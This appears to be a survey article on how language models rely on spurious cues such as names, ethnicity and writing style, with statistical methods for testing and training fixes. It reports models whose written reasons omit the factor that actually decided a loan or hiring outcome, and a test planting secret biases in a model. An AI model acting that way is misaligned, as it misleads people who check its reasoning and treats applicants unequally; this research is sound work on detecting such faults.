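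Overcorrection should probably be stronger when the prompt states a person's race than when only a name suggests it. All six differences that Young and Matthews found came from stated labels. But in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without reasoning, the difference for Black men was almost as large with names (0.14 points) as with stated labels (0.15 points), though less certain. Overcorrection in favour of minorities in general also doesn't explain why East Asian doctors gained almost nothing in the main physician study.

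Training text could itself produce a preference for a disadvantaged group, because it contains many articles that criticise unequal treatment as well as records of it. A model trained on reports that doctors undertreat Black patients' pain might learn to recommend more treatment for them. None of these studies separated this effect from that of later training. Researchers could do so by testing copies of an open model from each training stage, as Parikh did with recommendations.

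Individual names are a third possibility, and the evidence for their influence is more direct. Gillani and Baig found significant differences between names within the same gender and ethnic group, which shouldn't occur if the models were responding only to the group. In one test by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3's apparent tendency to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's came almost entirely from one of the two White male names. Other patients' ratings were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

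The preference for female names seems more general. Bhetwal and colleagues found it in all five models, using sentences that didn't involve choosing between candidates on merit. A female doctor's advantage might therefore come partly from a broad preference for female names rather than from a judgment about doctors. This doesn't explain the broader preference, which training against discrimination could have partly caused.

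The measured bias also depends on the type of question. A slight bias toward one of two doctors can be hidden when a model gives both the same whole-number rating, but can show up when it has to choose between them. Young and Matthews cite a study of hiring, lending and medical triage in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction, while the choice between rating and ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones. They also cite research with 14.8 million prompts in which different clues that a person belonged to the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways.

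A higher number does not always mean better treatment. More opioids could mean better pain relief or a greater risk of addiction, and a mental health assessment that a patient doesn't need may be intrusive. The labels may also bring in associations with particular subjects. Text about homelessness often mentions drugs, which could lead a model both to estimate a higher risk of addiction and to recommend opioids more often. That would produce the odd combination that Omar and colleagues found, even if the model had no general tendency to favour or disfavour homeless people.

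Name effects and the influence of the question have stronger evidence than overcorrection, mainly because researchers have tested them directly. These two effects can explain why studies disagree about ethnicity, but they don't fully explain why stated labels alone led some models to give Black patients higher pain ratings. Overcorrection remains a plausible cause of those higher ratings.

### When a personal attribute is relevant

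Some advice should depend on who the person is. A doctor who sees a woman of childbearing age with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy. Ancestry can matter too, because sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is more common in people with African ancestry. A model that ignored these facts would give worse advice, even though it would pass a test that checks whether its recommendations stay the same when these details change.

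The same attribute can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to the next. Ancestry affects the chance that a patient has sickle cell disease. Once the diagnosis is known, it should not affect the estimate of how much a crisis hurts:

P(pain | diagnosis, symptoms, ancestry) = P(pain | diagnosis, symptoms).

Studies of pain apply the same principle as with the surname and the passport by giving the model the diagnosis or the main findings and changing only the patient's identity. One of Young and Matthews's six cases was a sickle cell crisis, where race might be relevant, so they repeated the analysis without that case and reached the same conclusions.

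Researchers can also ask clinicians for the correct answer, but that answer may no longer apply if they change the case. Roy and colleagues added mental health conditions, opioid tolerance and earlier chronic pain to some of their cases. These factors can justify a different dose, so the expert's original answers no longer counted as correct. For those cases, the researchers could test only whether patients with the same medical history received the same dose regardless of race and sex.

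Comparing labelled patients with an unlabelled one, as in the studies by Omar and colleagues, shows how much a label changes the answer but not whether it should. Income, for example, can be a reason to choose a cheaper drug, but it doesn't affect whether a head injury needs a scan. In the physician study, the models took money into account sensibly in at least one respect. They valued a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 at $366 a visit for a patient new in town, but at only $47 for an uninsured patient paying out of pocket.

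The restaurant results are harder to classify. Someone who mixes Hindi and English may be more likely to want Indian food, so a small shift could improve the average recommendation. But many such users will want something else, and they didn't ask for Indian food. To test whether an explicit request overrides the effect of dialect, researchers could add "I'd like a burger" to every version of the question and check whether the lists still differed. They could also leave the request vague and check whether the model asked what kind of food the user wanted.

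## Testing a model for hidden dependence

One way to catch a model that relies on a spurious correlation is to run many counterfactual pairs and count how often the decision changes. This is more reliable than checking the model's confidence or reading the reasons it gives, two quick checks that each miss many cases.

### Confidence

A model's confidence may not reveal when it is guessing from a spurious correlation. Wang and colleagues tested this with their 20,000 fictional people. They trained small models on 10,000 of them, using 50 differently worded descriptions of each person, then asked about people who weren't in the training data. They tried five ways of detecting the made-up answers, most based on the probabilities the model gave to its words and one on its internal activity. Some worked well when surnames carried no information, but most were unreliable when a surname determined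 the attribute 90% of the time.

The researchers also trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. As the surname link grew stronger, the models refused less often and answered more questions about known people incorrectly. Increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help. The misleading clue could also be stylistic. When the researchers tied a question's phrasing to the attribute it asked about, a detector based on how predictable the answer was went from nearly perfect to poor.

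The researchers then looked for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, using short factual questions from a public test. Nobody knows how strong the correlations in these models' training data are, so the researchers used the same Wikipedia overlap scores as in the Sarita Adve example. With more overlap, the models reported higher confidence and gave more consistent answers over ten attempts. This does not by itself indicate a problem, because well-documented facts also have high overlap. The two open models provided stronger evidence, because most detectors were barely better than chance at identifying their wrong answers in the group with the most overlap. The researchers could not run all the detectors on GPT-5 because they had no access to its internal workings.

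Their theoretical explanation is that the ability to generalise also produces the misplaced confidence. Suppose that 99% of cases in one region of the possible inputs have the same answer, while the answers in another region are random. A model that generalises well will have high confidence throughout the first region, including on cases it has never seen, and low confidence in the second. A detector that flags low confidence will therefore miss the model's errors on the other 1% of cases in the first region. A model that only memorised individual examples would avoid this, but it would be useless on new cases. The proof covers a simpler kind of model and very wide neural networks, so it is only suggestive for language models.

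The confidence may even be accurate on average. A model that guessed from the surname in the earlier example and reported 90% confidence would be well calibrated. But it would report the same 90% for Mr Petkov as for the people who fit the rule, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify the minority examples.

### Stated reasons

The chain of thought that many models write before answering may not mention what determined the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that information from the prompt can reach the answer through the written reasoning, or it can affect the answer directly, in which case someone reading the reasoning won't see it.

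*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", flagged possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. Each explanation sounds plausible by itself, and only comparing them reveals the problem. Across 1,490 such pairs, the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often. It gave ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the cases where the change in ethnicity affected its decision.

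How often models mention an influence depends on the test. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues cite another study in which reasoning models acknowledged a planted cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Both studies used artificial hints, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. These hints may be easier to recognise than the influence of a name.

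Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a non-reasoning model built from the same pretrained model. About a hundred factors significantly changed each model's loan decisions, and each model cited all but three of them in its written reasons. Such reasons can therefore reveal most of what influences a decision, but training a model to reason did not expose the rest.

A model's written reasoning may also change very little when its decision changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions. Explanations for opposite decisions were about 96% as similar to each other as explanations for the same decision.

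Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that the model used it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' likely ethnicity far more often than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. In loan decisions, it sometimes added that the ethnicity was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". An experiment is needed to check whether that was true.

### The counterfactual test

The basic experiment has five steps:

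1. Choose one feature and one decision to record. For a shopping assistant, the feature could be a brand name and the decision whether the model recommends that product.
2. Write many counterfactual pairs for that feature, each with a different buyer or product.
3. Collect the model's decision on both versions under the same settings. Young and Matthews also used the same random seed for both versions, a number that fixes the random draws in sampling.
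4. Count the pairs in which the decision flipped, separately for each direction.
5. Test whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would produce.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether the writing is formal or casual, with these results:

| | Casual version approved | Casual version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal version approved** | 500 | 60 |
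| **Formal version rejected** | 25 | 415 |

The 915 pairs with the same decision on both versions contain no evidence of a preference for either style. That leaves 85 flips. If the style made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the statistic is

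χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 25)² / 85 = 14.4.

Chance alone would produce a statistic at least this large about 0.015% of the time (p ≈ 0.00015). The effect size is (60 − 25)/1,000, or 3.5 percentage points in favour of the formal version, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 5.3 points.

The pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it removes a lot of random variation caused by differences between applicants. The model approved 560 formal applications and 525 casual ones. If these had come from two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants each, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.12, and the researchers could not have ruled out chance.

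The formula is less reliable when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study in which only eight of 21 children changed status after a treatment, seven in one direction and one in the other. The formula gives p = 0.034, while an exact coin-toss calculation gives 0.070. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p value, which subtracts the probability of the exact result observed:

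0.070 − 0.031 = 0.039.

In the 9,595 scenarios examined, the mid-p test's false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5%, while the exact test was too conservative and missed more real effects. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20 flips.

McNemar's test detects only a preference in one direction. If 43 decisions had flipped one way and 42 the other, the statistic would be almost zero, even though 85 decisions changed when the style did. This could happen if the model favoured formal writing for business loans and casual writing for holidays. Researchers can check for this by testing each type of case separately.

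The flips could also be random, so Young and Matthews measured the noise floor. They cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Random changes tend to occur equally in both directions, so they can hide a real preference without creating a false one. If random changes added 40 flips in each direction to the loan example, the effect would still be 3.5 points, but the statistic would fall from 14.4 to 7.4 and the p-value would rise to about 0.006.

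### Searching for unknown factors

A researcher has to suspect a feature before testing it. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step to look for what they call unverbalized biases. A feature is an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts the model's decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. They use "bias" in the statistical sense and leave open whether a particular shift is unfair.

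Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might influence a decision. It did not see the tested model's answers, so it could not choose factors to fit them. For each factor, a language model then wrote two versions of an application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and another model checked that nothing else important had changed. In the hiring task, this check rejected 167 of 260 factors, and removing three duplicates left 90.

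The researchers first dropped every factor that the tested model cited in more than 30% of its ordinary answers. They tested the remaining factors on about 200 pairs and then on larger and larger samples, up to 2,500 pairs for loans.

Testing so many factors risks false positives. With 100 irrelevant factors and the usual threshold of 0.05, about five would appear significant by chance. The researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of factors tested. The formal-writing result would still be significant if 100 factors were tested, when the threshold is 0.0005, but not if 400 were tested, when it is 0.000125.

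Checking the results several times also raises the risk that a chance imbalance can pass for a real effect at one of the checks. The researchers therefore required stronger evidence early on. After a quarter of the data, the imbalance had to be twice as many standard deviations from an even split as at the end. They also stopped testing a factor once it had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The early stopping rules saved about a third of the work.

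Many of the hidden factors involved gender or ethnicity, and in every such case the effect favoured women or minority applicants. That agrees with several of the results on names and hiring, and Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest overcorrection in training as a possible cause without claiming to have shown it. The search also found an effect of religion and three factors that earlier studies of these tasks had not tested:

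| Factor that raised approval | Decision | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority instead of majority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4: 3.7 |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B: 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.8; Gemma 3 12B: 3.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.4; Gemma 3 12B: 3.3 |

The religion result came from adding one sentence about the applicant's affiliation. Claude cited religion as a reason in 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

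A factor can be hidden in one task and openly discussed in another. Good English raised approval by 21.5 points in hiring, much more than in loans, but it appeared in 79% of the model's explanations, so an employer could see its influence by reading them. The search tends to leave out the largest effects because they usually appear in models' explanations.

To find out how many hidden factors the search might miss, the researchers planted 40 biases in Gemma 3 27B, using secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants without mentioning it. The search found 34 of them and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the language model that checked the explanations wrongly classified them as citing the planted factor.

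The same approach could work for product advice. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that researchers could replace the yes-or-no decision with another measurement, such as how often an answer mentions something. For example, researchers could let a language model propose features of shoppers' requests and then count how often each feature changed the recommended brand.

### Correlations in the data that a model doesn't use

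UNMASK, an automated method, starts from the data instead. It looks for suspicious patterns in a training set and then checks whether a particular model depends on them. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) tested it mainly on two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, which they had trained to judge how one sentence relates to another, the same task as in SNLI.

In UNMASK, a language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short true-or-false rule. One rule might check whether the second sentence contains "never" or "no". A computer can run the rule on every example, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the pattern is present. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

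UNMASK then looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong answer. If the tested model gives that wrong answer unusually often, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. UNMASK uses the original rule to confirm that the pattern is gone and a second language model to check that the correct answer has not changed. If the edit clearly lowers the probability of the label associated with the pattern, UNMASK counts the tested model as using the pattern.

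BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns that reached this stage and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, yet neither model relied on it. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model depends on it, but not proof that it does.

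Ravuru and Srivastava found words strongly linked to positive or negative labels in two sets of film reviews. They had enough examples to test 13 of these links, and BERT did not depend on any of them. When an edit replaced the word but kept the opinion, BERT's prediction barely changed, which is correct for a word like "amazing".

They also ran the search on RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences that developers use to test reward models. The preference labels correlated with length and formatting, and among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted the label. Some of these correlations may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. The researchers had no reward model to test at this stage, so the results don't show what any model has learned from the data.

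### Edits that change more than one thing

It is hard to change only one thing in a text. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues illustrate formal writing with a pair of loan applications. The casual applicant wants to "take a nice vacation". The formal one describes the vacation as much needed and adds that the family is coming too, so the model might have responded to the family rather than the tone.

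Names pose a similar problem because they rarely point to a single attribute, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what applicants' names suggested to them. One model associated 93% of the names typical of Black people with lower social status, another associated none of them, and a panel of people associated 56%. If a name changes a decision, the cause could therefore be race, class or how familiar the name is. Separating these causes would require names that differ in only one of these respects.

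Even a harmless rewording can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Almost all of the changes after the gender swap could therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording.

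A recommended control is to compare each edit with paraphrases that change a similar share of the text, because larger edits change the model's answer more often. For one triage question, a small Llama model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%.

Yang and colleagues applied this comparison to the study by Gourabathina and colleagues on gender and tone in patients' messages. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, all for highly expressive language in the smaller of two models. Comparing the edits only with repeated runs of the original prompt would have been too lenient. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than paraphrasing did.

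These results don't prove that gender and tone had no influence. The study used only 100 medical cases, and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. The method can find an effect with enough data. In a test with 4,472 biographies, changing the person from male to female lowered a model's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" by about 40%. Because the model usually gave one answer a very high probability, the final choice flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than with a paraphrase. A test that counts flips can easily miss such a shift. Measuring the change in the model's probabilities is much more sensitive, but many companies don't provide those probabilities.

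McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction, which offers some protection against the effects of random rewording. Those effects shouldn't consistently favour women, so they should mostly cancel out. But if an unintended change always accompanies the feature, such as a mention of family in every formal version, its effect won't cancel out, and a larger sample will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

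### Unrealistic cases and missing ideas

Artificial test cases can also distort the result. A real lender would rarely see a janitor with an income of $156,564, so it was reasonable for Claude to doubt the figure, but not for its doubts to depend on ethnicity. Still, a model's treatment of such odd cases may not predict how it treats ordinary applicants, because conflicting details make a weak clue more likely to decide the outcome.

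Simple sentence templates may also exaggerate differences. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared template sentences with more natural paraphrases and found that models' internal activity differed about half as much between demographic groups in the paraphrases. It did not test decisions, so it's unclear whether differences in those would also fall by half. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by starting with real requests and editing them as little as possible.

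An automated search can also miss a factor because no person or model suggests it. The method of Arcuschin and colleagues depends on a language model's suggestions, and UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short rule. Such a rule can count words or headings but can't easily capture a text's subject or style.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by starting with the model's behaviour. The paper's system, CHIVE, collects 30 answers to each of many real prompts, and a language model looks for something unexpected in the answers. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

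In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that produced a random number from two inputs called "max" and "min". The code could return anything from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, typically 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. The model had relied on the names instead of working through the calculation, much as other models guessed a medicine's ingredients from its name. Few researchers would have thought to test the names of those two inputs.

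CHIVE is best at finding large effects. An edit counted as changing the behaviour only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points. A three-point preference would be almost impossible to notice in 30 answers, and each recommendation might look sensible on its own. Searches that start from behaviour are therefore likely to find different problems than searches that start from suspected factors.

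### Small effects

The smallest effect that a paired test can reliably find depends on the number of pairs *n*, the share of pairs that flip *d*, and how strict the threshold is. For an 80% chance of finding the effect, it is roughly

smallest effect = (*z* + 0.84) · √(*d*/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.29 for a threshold of 0.001. If 20% of pairs flip, 1,600 pairs are enough to find an effect of 3.1 points at the usual threshold, but only 4.6 points at the stricter one. A search through many factors needs something like the stricter threshold. To find an effect of one point, it would need about 34,000 pairs.

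As with the choice of doctors, a small preference can affect many people. If 100,000 people from minority religions applied for loans and the 3.7-percentage-point effect held for all of them, about 3,700 more would be approved than if the same applications had named the majority religion. A human loan officer with the same preference would affect far fewer people, and other officers might have different preferences.

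The measured size of a small effect is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds, partly because their strict thresholds exclude borderline effects. That is a good reason to think there are more hidden factors than they found, but their estimates of individual effects could still be too high. Results selected by a high threshold will include more overestimates than underestimates, especially if testing stops as soon as a result passes. A second test on new cases, with the number of pairs fixed in advance, would give a less biased estimate.

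## Correcting the training data and the training method

Developers who control the training can reduce a model's dependence on a spurious feature by giving minority examples more weight, writing new ones, or changing the instructions given to the model during training. Most of these methods began with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and some are hard to apply to a model that writes its own answers.

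### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, the measure of error used in training, so a large group of examples can outweigh a small one. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the model weights θ that minimise

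max {L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)},

where L₁(θ) is the average loss on group 1, L₂(θ) the average loss on group 2, and so on. Each group combines one answer with one value of the spurious feature.

Suppose the famous brand is the right recommendation in 90% of the training examples and the wrong one in the other 10%. Training could produce either of these models:

| Model | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
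|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the brand | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| Reads the product details | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favors the model that relies on the brand, because its average loss is slightly lower. Group DRO favors the model that does not rely on the brand by giving more weight to any group whose loss is currently high, then updating the model on the reweighted examples.

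Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on MultiNLI, a dataset for the same inference task as SNLI, in which words such as "never" often appear in examples labeled as contradictions. Group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7% and lowered its average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. But it worked only when the researchers stopped training early. A large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is near zero in all groups, group DRO has no high-loss group to focus on. Without early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 66.4%, barely better than with ordinary training.

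A strong penalty on large weights also prevents a model from fitting the training data perfectly. On bird photographs whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6% with group DRO, but lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3% with ordinary training. The drop is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that such a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature.

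The main drawback of group DRO is that somebody has to know the spurious feature in advance and label every training example for it, all 206,175 of them in MultiNLI. A computer can find negation words, but people might have to read each text to label a less obvious feature.

### Finding minority examples without labelling them all

A model that relies on a shortcut gets many minority examples wrong, so developers can use its errors to help find them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are minority examples, and the first model misclassifies 400 of them along with 100 others. If the developer includes each misclassified example 20 times, the minority share rises from 5% to about 42%.

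Training a second model with the first model's errors repeated in the data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points across two image tasks and two text tasks, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. The developer still needs group labels for a small validation set, to decide how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors. The method also repeats examples that the first model gets wrong for other reasons, such as incorrect labels.

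Last-layer retraining is meant for networks that have already learned the core feature but give it too little weight. The developer keeps everything except the final layer fixed, then retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). It takes little compute because the final layer is a small part of the network. Nguyen retrained the final layer on data that the earlier layers had not seen, and reported better results than group DRO on image and text classification in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022). Retraining the last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned the core feature, as seems to have happened in Shah and colleagues' most extreme experiments.

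A method from June 2026 removes most of the training data instead. Fazla and Hashemi first train a model that concentrates on the examples that are easiest for it, so it learns mainly the spurious feature. They then train a second model to predict what the first one can't. They score how difficult each example is for each model by its average loss during training. The method keeps examples that were hard for the first model, where the spurious feature probably fails, and fills the remaining places using the second model's scores. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the selected 10% of the data, without group labels.

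The table compares these methods on the bird photographs.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Just Train Twice | For a validation set | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| Group DRO | For all training examples | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | None | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Last-layer retraining | For a small balanced set | 92.1% | 96.7% |

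Fazla and Hashemi took the figures for the three older methods from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain small gaps. Ordinary training on a random 10% of the photographs reached only 62.2% accuracy on the worst group, which shows that the choice of examples produced the gain. They ran every method in their comparison themselves on a set of car photographs, where worst-group accuracy was 84.3% for their selection, 77.5% for last-layer retraining and 71.3% for group DRO. They tested their selection only on images.

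### Groups in text that a model writes

Groups are easy to define for a classifier because it has a fixed set of labels to combine with the spurious feature. A request for a laptop recommendation can have thousands of acceptable replies, so it has no single label to use in this way. A high loss is also harder to interpret in a language model, since a word may be hard to predict only because it is a rare name. The final layer of a language model helps choose every word it writes, so retraining that layer on balanced product advice could also change much of the model's other output.

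Researchers have adapted group DRO to language models mainly by redefining the groups. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by whether they contain gendered or religious wording. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, which may improve results on hard problems but doesn't target any particular shortcut.

Preference training is a more natural fit, because raters' choices supply a right and a wrong answer. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives more weight to groups whose preferences the model has fitted poorly, with an adjustment to avoid disadvantaging small groups. *TPO* (2026) extends DPO to cover the worst case in the preferences and prompts as well as in the mix of groups.

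For product advice, a developer could separate requests where the best-known brand meets the buyer's hard limits from those where it doesn't. Software could check limits such as price or number of seats. Sorting requests would be much harder when several products meet every limit and the best choice depends on taste.

### Writing the missing examples

If the data contains too few minority examples to reweight, a developer can write more. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of existing examples with a small edit that changes the correct answer but leaves the spurious feature in place. The feature then appears equally often with both answers and no longer helps the model predict which is correct.

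Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a language model to write counterfactual examples for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which each premise is followed by a hypothesis. A small classifier trained on both sentences scored 89.4%. A classifier trained on the hypothesis alone still scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. The hypothesis alone can't determine the answer, so much of that score must come from shortcuts. For example, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction".

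Román Jaimes then followed these steps:

1. Score two-word phrases by how strongly they predict a label, with a smaller bonus for common phrases than the usual measure gives, so that "in the" doesn't top the list.
2. Sample examples that contain the 20 highest-scoring phrases for each label.
3. Have a language model edit the premise so that the same hypothesis needs a different label. A dog that jumps to catch a toy might now swim underwater to catch it.
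4. Keep the new example only if two other judging prompts, run on different models, both accept it.
5. Continue training the classifier on the original and edited examples, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples drawn afresh in each round.

The share of pairs for which the classifier got both the original and the edited version right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. When the last step left out the ordinary examples, accuracy on them fell to 84.1%, so the classifier had lost some of what it had learned.

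The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and contained many of the same kinds of phrase, so the gain shows only that the classifier stopped relying on those phrases. It may still rely on other shortcuts. The approach doesn't require fixed labels. For example, a developer training a shopping assistant could swap the brand names between two product descriptions and write a reply that still recommends the more suitable product.

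### Pairing current and outdated medical advice

When a guideline changes, text that contains the new advice is comparable to the minority examples. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the differences between current advice and its own answers. They showed the model recommendations from current US cancer guidelines and asked whether each was correct. When it answered that one was incorrect, they recorded what it would recommend instead and had it explain the difference. The non-current advice in the training material therefore came from the model itself and did not necessarily appear in an earlier guideline.

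The researchers turned these contrasts into four kinds of training question, all based on the same 2,530 patient cases. In the matching format, several similar patients share one list of possible answers, so the model has to work out which detail makes each answer right for one patient and wrong for another. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on determining how advanced the cancer was in 1,992 real cases. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% with the matching format and to between 61.5% and 62.7% with the others.

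All four formats contrasted the current advice with the model's own answer. The experiment therefore shows that the format matters, but it doesn't show how much the contrast adds to training on the current advice alone. The matching questions also differed in length and complexity, which may explain part of their advantage.

Older tests can hide this kind of progress, because a model that has learned the new guidelines should do worse against an outdated answer key. On the liver cancer questions in an older test set, 92.2% of which still agreed with current guidelines, the matching format raised the model's score from 63.1% to 82.1%. On the lung cancer questions, only 43.8% of which were still current, its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%.

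The updated model also kept its broader abilities. Its score on real conversations with clinicians rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263. Giving the original model retrieved guidelines lowered that score to 0.177, and two methods that edit individual facts inside a model lowered it below 0.10. The study covered only cancer and mainly one small model, though a Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar gain.

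### Reward models that ignore style

If a reward model gives higher scores to lists or long answers, preference training will pass that preference on to the language model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a way to train the reward model to avoid this bias without naming the unwanted features. A language model identifies qualities that should matter for a request and writes pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of them. Training on these pairs teaches the reward model to favor those qualities.

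A second set of pairs teaches the reward model what to ignore. The researchers take two answers to one question, attach them to an unrelated question and label the result a tie. For example, they might attach two answers about headphones, one with a bulleted list, to a question about tax returns. Neither answer helps, so the list shouldn't raise the score. A developer doesn't have to know that lists were the problem, because the tie also applies to any other difference in style between the answers. However, the ties only teach the reward model that style doesn't make an irrelevant answer better. It might still favour a list when both answers are relevant.

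*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the information inside the reward model that should determine the score from information such as length or flattery. When the researchers grouped answers to maths problems by length, the average reward was almost constant across the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That is the right result if longer solutions are no better. But in product advice, a longer answer may contain a comparison the buyer needs, so a developer wouldn't want to remove all effect of length.

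### Naming the unwanted feature during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the biased examples but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, which the developer removes after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested this on a model that scored restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4 and all others had a score of 0 to 2, while the test data reversed this pattern.

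During training, the researchers told the model that reviews in the ambiance category were more positive than other reviews. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Instructions about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, helped much less, and vague instructions did worse than specific ones.

The formula for surprising traits in fine-tuning suggests why this works. In the earlier example, a model that would mention a little-known brand with probability 0.01 had about 44 times as much error on the brand as on the advice. If an instruction to mention the brand raises that probability to 0.9, the two errors become equal, and training does much less to make mentioning the brand a habit. Wichers and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better,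 with a correlation of 0.90 in the review experiment.

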